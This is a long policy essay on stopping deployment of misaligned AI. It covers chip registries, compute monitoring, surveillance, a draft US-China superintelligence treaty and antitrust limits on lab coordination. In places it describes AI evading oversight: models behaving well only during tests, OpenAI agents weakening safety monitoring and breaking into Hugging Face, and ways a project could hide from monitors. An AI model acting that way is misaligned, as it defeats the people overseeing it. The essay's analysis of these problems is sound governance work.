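The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says representatives of the chipmaker Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

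Any registry of AI chips would start with large gaps. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 90 clusters of 5,000 chips each. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and developers can spread a training run across many buildings.

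Checking what the declared chips are doing is harder than counting them. A data center with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of them, there is no room for a large secret project. But if the measurements could be wrong by 5 per cent, 10.8 million chip-hours could go unnoticed, enough to run 5,000 chips for the full 90 days. Baker and colleagues' definition counts that as a large project.

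Much of the technology is not ready. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling chips and finds that those most useful for verifying treaties are the least developed. Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records. Software can recognize AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the computer's owner cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Secure meters inside chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in so few companies.

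Existing chips may also be too easy to tamper with. Baker and colleagues report several cases of individual researchers with little money breaking leading companies' hardware security. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, but that is only about a tenth of the Panopticon's annual cost. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could often make up for missing technology if governments gave them more physical access, and that visits to data centers could begin immediately.

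These steps establish which model a developer trained and allow inspectors to test it, but they don't show whether the model is aligned. If the model recognizes the tests and behaves well in them, an honest developer could pass every inspection and still deploy a misaligned system. Monitoring computing power therefore helps more with Type-2a vulnerabilities than with Type-0, because it could assure the parties to a treaty that nobody is racing in secret.

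### What would push monitoring toward individuals?

This kind of monitoring can leave private life largely alone only while dangerous AI requires a lot of hardware. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10,000 chips today, and better methods and better chips reduce the number by two-thirds each year. After three years it would take about 370 chips, and after five years about 40. Inspectors who started with a few giant data centers would also have to inspect universities and small companies, and eventually people's homes.

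Baker and colleagues doubt that monitoring could keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They see it as a way to oversee the most advanced systems, so that people can understand new capabilities and use them for defense before they spread. If defenses needed more time, governments could limit the production of chips, but that would be costly.

Published model weights would create the same problem sooner. Running a model takes much less hardware than training it, and once the weights are public, there is no training run left to detect. Baker and colleagues warn that checking small-scale use could mean monitoring consumer hardware, and they concede that an advanced model might be dangerous even without large-scale deployment. Guarding the weights before anyone releases or steals them would be far less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping them inside closely monitored data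 centers, though this would not address models that people have already downloaded.

Developers can also train one model on hardware in many places. A company obeying the law would usually prefer a few large data centers, but someone breaking an agreement would have reason to spread the work out. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small sites. They suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. The chips could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but they could not efficiently share the updates needed for a large training run with other groups.

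If these limits failed and a few people with ordinary computers could deploy a devastating system, the danger would be much closer to Type-1. That would strengthen the case for watching individuals, although cameras still could not show whether a system was aligned.

### Objections to watching everyone

One objection to mass surveillance is that very few people want to cause a catastrophe, so it would make more sense to screen people with access to dangerous technology. Terrorists with political aims might accept something less, and few members of groups such as doomsday cults have the necessary skills and equipment. This objection is only partly convincing for Type-1, because a single attacker may be enough. For misaligned AI, the number of malicious people hardly matters. Targeted oversight still suits AI well while only a few companies can deploy the most capable systems, but it would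 have to check what employees deploy, because background checks will not reveal overconfidence.

Constant surveillance would also do harm even if decent people ran it. People who know they may be watched are less likely to explore unpopular ideas or behave oddly. They might also trust one another less, and a society that relied on surveillance might neglect its other defenses.

Monitoring computing power avoids most of these drawbacks, but it also raises a privacy problem. Baker and colleagues propose requiring companies to declare how people use their models, which for a chatbot could include private conversations. They also propose technology that would let inspectors test this data and learn only the result, such as a pass or fail.

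Repression could also create some of the people that surveillance is supposed to catch. Ćirković calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities brand her a traitor and force her into a labor brigade. She comes to despise humanity and later invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the real-world apocalyptic residual. He recommends fighting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing their followers and victims.

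A novel cannot show how large this effect is, and Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire radicalized by environmentalism rather than repression. The effect's importance also depends on how well the surveillance works. If it stopped 90 per cent of attacks, repression would have to increase the number of attackers tenfold to cancel the benefit, but if it stopped only half, doubling the number would be enough.

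Careless AI developers do not act out of hatred, so repression is less likely to create more of them. It could still make them more dangerous, because those who feared the authorities might work in secret, where fewer colleagues could spot their mistakes, and might hide accidents that others could have learned from.

### A system ready for a tyrant

Bostrom warns that after someone publishes an easy method of mass destruction, governments might have only hours or days to respond. They could prepare by building a surveillance system and leaving most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a tyrant would only have to switch the system on.

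His answer is "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to approve the system before it could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with identities removed where possible. He adds that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a panic. But he admits that people might subvert the system, that its flaws might appear only after it had run normally for a while, and that it might inspire copies without the same safeguards.

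Requiring several permissions works only while the bodies that grant them remain independent. A ruler who can replace the judges, legislators and regulators can get permission from all of them. The argument for building a surveillance system in advance is weaker for AI that takes months to train, because inspectors would have longer to notice the training.

Controls on chips could give someone similar power. Under some proposals, chips would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a new license. Whoever issued the licenses could stop a dangerous project, but could also cripple a rival country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or letting inspectors see requests for licenses without being able to refuse them.

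The Panopticon would depend on AI, because no government could hire enough people to watch eight billion video feeds. To keep others from deploying misaligned AI, governments would have to deploy a system that could see into every home and influence whom the police investigated. If that system were misaligned, it would have much of the information it needed to undermine human control. OpenAI's agents have already weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

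Solving alignment would not make such a system safe, because a despot could use an obedient surveillance system as readily as a democracy could. It would also reduce the despot's need for human officers who might refuse an order. Software that checks chip records and power readings needs much less authority, and inspectors can confirm its findings by visiting the data center.

### Safer surveillance or faster defenses

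Despite these dangers, Nielsen thinks people should try to design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, based on mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He offers this as an alternative to research on provably safe AI, which he thinks would help only if the people building superintelligence had good intentions.

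Nielsen takes some encouragement from how little harm existing surveillance seems to have done to individuals. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet serious abuses seem rare. He also notes that surveillance agencies usually work with little outside oversight or competition, which suggests that many improvements are still untried. He does not propose Apple as a model for a government, and it would be a doubtful one, because Apple cannot imprison its customers and they can buy another phone. He leaves the design of a better system to future work.

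Confidential testing of AI models is a modest step in this direction. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, using security features built into chips. These features can let testers examine a model without seeing its weights, while keeping the test questions hidden from the developer. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. Still, privacy is much easier to guarantee when inspectors have a specific question about one model than when they search everyone's life for anything suspicious.

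Better defenses could reduce the need for surveillance, and Bostrom proposes differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. People working on a dangerous technology often say that somebody else will develop it if they don't. Bostrom replies that their work is a waste of effort unless it makes the technology arrive sooner, in which case even a month's delay could matter while others prepare defenses.

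Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports a similar idea called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", and favors defensive technologies that do not concentrate power in a central authority. Nielsen notes that Buterin wants market incentives to support such technologies, but that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out how to arrange this. A company that makes the whole world safer cannot charge everyone who benefits, so markets tend to provide too little protection.

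For misaligned AI, protective work includes alignment research, stronger security for computer networks and power grids, and tools for monitoring chips. Ansari estimates that if work on secure meters began now, they would not be widespread until 2032 to 2034. Governments could start registering chips and inspecting data centers much sooner, and use the time gained to build defenses. If those defenses were still inadequate when small groups could afford to train dangerous systems, governments would have to choose between much more intrusive monitoring and accepting the risk.

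## Does preventing it require global governance?

Inspectors can count a country's chips only if its government lets them in, and a government that hopes to win the AI race has a reason to refuse. Preventing the deployment of misaligned AI therefore depends partly on getting rival states to accept limits and keep to them. "Global governance" can mean anything from a treaty on one technology to a world government that can overrule any state. As long as only a few countries have developers who can build the most dangerous systems, something close to a treaty could be enough, if states can check on one another and punish violations.

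### Why Bostrom turns to global governance

Type-2a vulnerabilities require cooperation between states, because domestic surveillance does not stop states from racing or attacking one another. Bostrom points out that states have often failed to solve easier cooperation problems, and he thinks they would plausibly fail in a case like "safe first strike". With effective global governance, he writes, the solution "becomes trivial", because an institution above the states could forbid all of them to use the technology destructively. It could order them to dismantle their nuclear weapons and could send in inspectors, or it could keep its own arsenal as a buffer against anyone who tried to rebuild.

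Type-2b vulnerabilities lead to a similar conclusion. In the "worse global warming" scenario, a government that could enforce any environmental law perfectly might still not pass one, because its country would pay the full cost of cutting emissions and get only a share of the benefit. A global institution could make every state cut emissions.

The argument only briefly covers the hardest step, which is for states to create an institution they will obey on matters of survival. Their rivalry makes this difficult, though the rest is easy once they obey it.

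Bostrom asks for less than a full world government. The institution would have to solve only those coordination problems where failure would devastate civilization, among which he includes races to develop dangerous technologies. It could let states disagree about everything else. But on those problems it would have to bind even unwilling states, and an ordinary treaty would not be enough because states can refuse to join it or can leave it later.

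Whether AI requires such a high standard depends on what the rival states want. If each prefers mutual restraint to winning, it needs only good evidence that the others are holding back. A state that would rather win must also expect a penalty for trying. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10 and being the only one with superintelligence at 12. If a secret project has an even chance of discovery, a penalty greater than 4 would make restraint the better choice, even if discovery didn't stop the project. States could impose a penalty of that size through sanctions, without a world government. But if the government valued sole possession at 100, the penalty would have to exceed 180, and sanctions might not be enough.

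### Could one superpower do it?

Global governance could stabilize the world without being democratic or even agreed on. Considering only the vulnerable world hypothesis, and not other values such as legitimacy, Bostrom writes that it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He notes that this might be faster than negotiation, and that such a state would already amount to a weak or latent form of global governance.

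For AI, this route is close to circular. The United States cannot currently dictate terms to China, and the most likely way for either country to gain that much power is to build superintelligence first, which means taking the risk that the power is supposed to prevent.

Controlling the chip supply is a less dangerous way to gain power than building a superintelligence. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. States that control such bottlenecks can slow others down, but their advantage will shrink as China develops its own suppliers. And if the leaders of a dominant state wrongly believed that their own AI system was safe, nobody could stop them from deploying it.

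### Why not wait until the danger is plain?

If governments wait to set up global governance until a dangerous system is clearly on the way, they may still fail to cooperate. Bostrom's example is nuclear disarmament, which made little progress during the Cold War even though the danger was plain and eliminating most nuclear weapons could also have saved much of the more than $10 trillion the world spent on them.

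Even willing governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. One country may hold out for years, and by the time it is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The interval between a danger becoming obvious and protection having to be in place could be short. It could even be negative, if people can plausibly deny the danger until it is too late.

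Bostrom allows that a greater danger might produce a greater will to act, but calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent than arms control, but arms control is a closer match for AI because both involve national security. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. If AI talks began now and took as long, they would end in late 2035.

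Waiting would also make an AI agreement harder to enforce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that inspectors can concentrate on training only as long as no existing model is dangerous to run. Once a dangerous model exists, they would also have to monitor how people use AI, which is more intrusive. By then, chips would have spread further, and governments might have built secret data centers.

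Acting early has drawbacks too, because negotiators who don't yet know which systems are dangerous have to guess where to set the limits and may forbid harmless work. Governments could reduce this risk by drafting the agreement's text, training inspectors and exchanging information before they restrict anything. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their agreement in stages like these.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

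Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence built with anything like current methods likely to cause human extinction. Their draft would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations).

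| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with approved methods, if US and Chinese inspectors at the site both consent in writing |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

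The ban would begin below the scale of some models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. People could keep using such models but could not train larger ones.

Owners of clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have 120 days to place them in declared facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. That many chips could perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors would use many of the methods already proposed for monitoring computing power.

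Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a model that now takes 16 chips two years to train would take them 27 days. The transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

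Participating countries would therefore have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work on general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips. US and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They admit that a new approach to AI might require only a few people and ordinary computers, which would be much harder to detect.

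The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, and other powerful states might join later. Each member could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body, and the council could act only by consensus. Countries outside the agreement would have no legal access to AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country broke the rules or tried to build superintelligence outside them, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project, for instance by disabling its chips.

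The halt would last until the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and wide agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might be too short.

### Would the draft work?

One weakness is that a cheat might be able to hide a small cluster of chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data center with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the banned scale in about 12 days, and 100 would reach it in four months. They deliberately set the limit below the scale they consider dangerous, so reaching it would not be an immediate disaster. A training run a hundred times larger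 would take the 1,000 chips more than three years, but that margin would shrink if secret research improved the algorithms.

A more basic problem with inspections is that the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. A country suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had agreed to the inspection by consensus. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. In place of guaranteed inspections, they rely on each power's spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. A blocked inspection would also be a warning sign, though not proof of cheating.

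The draft is outdated in one respect. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research substantially, so inspectors could mostly ignore how those models were used. In 2026, however, Chen and colleagues' AI agents outperformed human researchers at correcting known alignment failures. Similar agents might be able to improve algorithms, so an agreement signed today would probably have to restrict how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

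How long a halt could last also depends on how many countries join it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. An agreement between the two could therefore delay development without global enforcement, but it could not sustain a halt for decades.

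### Would the authority be more dangerous than the AI?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse centralized chips and lists of researchers to oppress people. They reply that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give unrivaled power to the one to ten people who controlled it. This reply fits poorly with their view that developers are unlikely to solve alignment in time, since a misaligned system would not give anyone lasting power. Their stronger argument is that extinction is worse than a higher risk of oppression. They also propose safeguards, such as shared control and narrowly defined powers, that would reduce the risk of misuse.

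In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. He wants people to weigh the dangers of governance in extreme scenarios along with its benefits. Bostrom's thought experiments mostly concern worlds with too little governance, but one can also imagine worlds with too much, such as one where a world authority bans the research needed to stop a plague. A narrow AI agreement could do similar harm by delaying systems that would have cured diseases, but it would leave other fields of research alone.

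Maxwell Tabarrok goes further and argues that a global state would increase existential risk. It would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures and suppress any invention that might create a rival. Many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that states inflicted on their own people. A global state would also want powerful weapons and AI for itself. Tabarrok adds that a state with the power to solve a problem may not use it. National governments could end wasteful farm and fossil fuel subsidies, but they keep them because the small groups that benefit lobby hard.

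Bostrom considers part of this danger in a note. Today, leaders who kill much of their population usually provoke revolts and wreck their economies. A reliable AI police force and robot workers could remove both risks, but he thinks they might also remove much of the motive, since the ruler would already be secure and rich.

Most of Tabarrok's case applies only to a general world authority. He accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that something similar might restrain other very dangerous technologies without the overreach he expects from such an authority. But two of his objections also apply to a narrow AI treaty. Law-abiding countries might stop their research while reckless ones continued, and governments might use the rules to protect large companies or their own military projects. Scher and colleagues try to prevent the first problem by cutting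 off chips to countries that stay out of the treaty. They do less to prevent the second, because their rules for sensitive sites could give foreign inspectors less access to military data centers.

Another economist, Bryan Caplan, considers how long tyranny could last in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past totalitarian regimes softened partly because new leaders lost faith in the system and partly because freer, richer countries showed that life could be better. A world government would remove that comparison. Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He raises this to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one and lowers it to 0.1 per cent if the number doesn't fall.

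These figures are guesses, as Caplan says. But suppose a single world state would eliminate a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from AI, and that lasting tyranny would be just as bad. On his figures, the world state would do more harm than good, because it would add at least 20 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. A treaty between existing countries would avoid most of this added risk, because it would leave their number unchanged. Domination by one superpower might not, even if other countries remained formally independent.

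Hobson and Corry criticize the language of security. When leaders describe something as a threat to survival, they can claim exceptional powers and cut debate short. If they claim to be protecting all of humanity, they can extend those powers across borders. This criticism does apply to a narrow agreement. Scher and colleagues' draft would deny chips to countries outside it "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Those countries would have no vote on the policy, and two governments would decide when the emergency was over. Giving more countries a say and requiring regular votes to renew the halt would partly address this criticism but would slow decisions.

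Nathan Sears (2020), by contrast, thinks in *Existential Security* that such threats should be treated as security problems, as long as the aim is to protect humankind. He argues that policies built around national security could make threats to human survival worse. In the AI race, for example, a government that considers only its own security may see a rival's progress as the main danger and speed up. Sears's approach would give both governments a reason to slow down, but it would not settle who may speak for humankind, the question on which Hobson and Corry's objection depends.

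### One mistake for everyone

A well-meaning authority would still face the Type-0 problem of approving an unsafe system by mistake. In another note, Bostrom concedes that policing or global governance might increase the world's total vulnerability. For example, he says leaders with powerful surveillance might be more likely to make foolish decisions that create Type-0 vulnerabilities, but they might also be less likely to.

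A central decision can still be safer than many separate ones, because a misaligned superintelligence released in one country would threaten all the others. Suppose a new system has a fatal flaw, and each regulator has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing it. If five countries decide separately and one approval is enough to cause a global catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent. With a single world regulator, it is 10 per cent. If the United States and China must both approve the system, it is 1 per cent.

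The 1 per cent figure holds only if the two countries judge independently, so it would make sense for each to develop and run its own tests.

Requiring two approvals makes the opposite mistake, blocking a safe system, more common. If each regulator independently has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a safe system, requiring both to approve it raises the chance of blocking it from 10 to 19 per cent. The regulators can correct this mistake by reviewing the system again, as long as they are willing to change their minds. Under the draft agreement, however, a single country that benefited from the limits could keep them in place indefinitely.

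A central authority that approves only one method also loses a source of evidence, because countries that use different methods can learn from one another's small failures. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might eventually give way to a single AI project under global monitoring. That project would face no pressure from rivals, but nobody could compare it with other projects, and it would need critics with the power to stop it.

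### Are states already obliged to act?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when serious and irreversible harm is possible. Governments have mostly applied this principle to the environment, but they argue that it has become a general principle of international law. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which in their view requires states to act against threats to life, even uncertain ones.

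They think existing rules leave this duty unmet. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and requires a way to shut certain systems down safely, but it does not directly address extinction. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI risks, does not specifically address extinction either.

If Druzin and colleagues are right, negotiators would not have to create a new duty to regulate, and citizens could accuse an inactive government of breaking the law. But lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. A duty to regulate also does not set a limit on training or guarantee that a rival will obey one. A government that feared losing the race could pass a weak law and claim to have met its duty.

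The precautionary principle also applies to the remedy, because a world government might become a permanent tyranny, which would be a serious and irreversible harm. The principle therefore gives clearer support to an agreement that has narrow powers and can be ended than to a general world authority.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. The two governments have since begun to talk about the danger, and after a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

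Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

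An incident channel resembles the early steps that Scher and colleagues recommend, and it could help each government learn from the other's accidents. But according to these outlets, neither side accepted a limit on training or agreed to admit foreign inspectors in the talks. The promise about military decisions would not cover a company that deployed a misaligned system in its own data center. The aim of keeping AI "under human control" would cover that case, but both governments could sincerely endorse it and still race, each believing that its own developers had control.

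## Could agreement among a few leading developers be enough?

The United States and China have not accepted any limit on training, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems could agree on limits among themselves. If only a handful of companies can build a dangerous system, preventing its deployment depends on whether a few executives can reach a deal. These companies are all American, so the US government could enforce the deal without a world authority, at least until developers in other countries caught up.

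### Why a small group might cooperate

An agreement with few members has fewer ways to fail. Suppose each company independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a promise to hold back. The chance that every company keeps it is about 81 per cent with four companies and about 0.6 per cent with a hundred. Four companies also form six pairs of rivals that need to watch each other, compared with 4,950 pairs among a hundred.

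Members of a small group also deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose a company that secretly broke the agreement would earn an extra $3 billion before its rivals noticed, but would then lose $500 million every quarter because they had stopped holding back too. After six quarters, the losses would cancel the gain. These losses would deter only a company that expected to face the same rivals two years later. They would do little to deter one that hoped to win a decisive strategic advantage before then.

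Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that make a developer more willing to cooperate:

- High trust: it expects the others to cooperate.
- Shared upside: it gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- Low advantage: it gains little by racing while the others hold back.
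- Shared downside: it does badly if nobody cooperates.

An invented example shows how these conditions interact. A company assigns a value of 10 to both companies holding back, 8 to racing while its rival holds back, 3 to both racing, and 0 to holding back alone. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 8p + 3(1 − p). The company should therefore hold back only if p is greater than 0.6. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival early enough for the company to resume work, so that holding back alone is worth 2. The threshold then falls to 1/3.

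Even small groups can fail to coordinate. Bostrom mentions that the real Szilard, like the one in his thought experiment, tried to persuade fellow physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. In 1939 Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway. Restraint over nuclear weapons has gone somewhat better. Bostrom notes that only nine states have them, partly because of treaties, and that nobody has used one in war since 1945.

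### Who would have to agree?

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) counts these three companies and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as the four biggest AI labs. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail by three or four months on general benchmarks and roughly four to seven months in hacking.

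Chinese developers are much further behind in hardware. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A separate Epoch AI analysis of chip production finds that Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

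If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer with 7 per cent of the leader's hardware would need about 2.4 years to match the leader's model. Chinese developers with so little hardware are only months behind, probably because they can copy published methods and train their models on American models' answers. Another likely reason is that leading companies don't devote a whole data center to a single model. If copying explains much of their speed, Chinese progress would slow when American progress did.

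American policy could also narrow the hardware gap. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that if the United States sold China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain computing power that its own chipmakers could not match before 2028 or 2029.

### What have the companies promised?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that Fortune (2026) describes as a request for the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. On the morning of September 12, Amodei (2026) started an exchange among the leaders of the big labs with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months similarly misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet. Within nine hours, the leaders of all four big labs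 had endorsed a slower pace, but they did not agree on what that pace would be.

Amodei's first proposal is for each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November.

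Evaluators inside a company could notice a breach of the agreement long before its rivals saw a new product. A company that had let evaluators in voluntarily could also remove them, but its rivals would probably take that as a warning.

The closest thing to a shared testing standard is a White House accord of September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits would be independent and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering making the accord binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,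 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Auditors could discover that a company had skipped a test, but a company could pass every audit and still race its competitors.

Promises to pause have a weaker record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Anthropic's policy once required it to stop training a model that crossed a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

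By June, Anthropic was making a conditional offer. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses a detailed scheme for doing this, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others.
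3. The others pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and look for ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

A breach of the agreement would be hard to see from outside, because a company can train a model without releasing it. Its rivals would depend on evaluators, whistleblowers and records of computing power to detect the breach.

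The leading companies have not implemented such a scheme. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposed laws to slow it down and to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. He described Anthropic's first steps as voluntary and unilateral. Within nine months, Anthropic had given up a pledge to pause alone, offered to pause with others, and then asked for a law that would slow everyone down.

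A developer could also promise to help a leader instead of racing it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If every developer kept such a promise, falling behind would be much less frightening. But OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and Felstead points out that each lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors. OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has broken its promise or thinks the conditions have not been met.

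Companies have been more willing to share information about dangers. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities. In 2026 the most useful reports were public, such as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. If a company hid an incident, the victim or an embedded evaluator might discover it, but people outside the company might never notice an incident confined to its own computers.

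### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

American antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a joint pause. The Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A judge might see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output. Felstead writes that a company pausing by itself raises little antitrust concern, while a formal agreement to pause raises a lot. Separate contracts with a common auditor would fall in between.

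The terms that would make an agreement effective also create antitrust risk. If the companies specify in writing what triggers a pause, how they will verify it and what happens to a company that cheats, they produce evidence of an agreement among competitors. Safety may not be an adequate defense. When a professional association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

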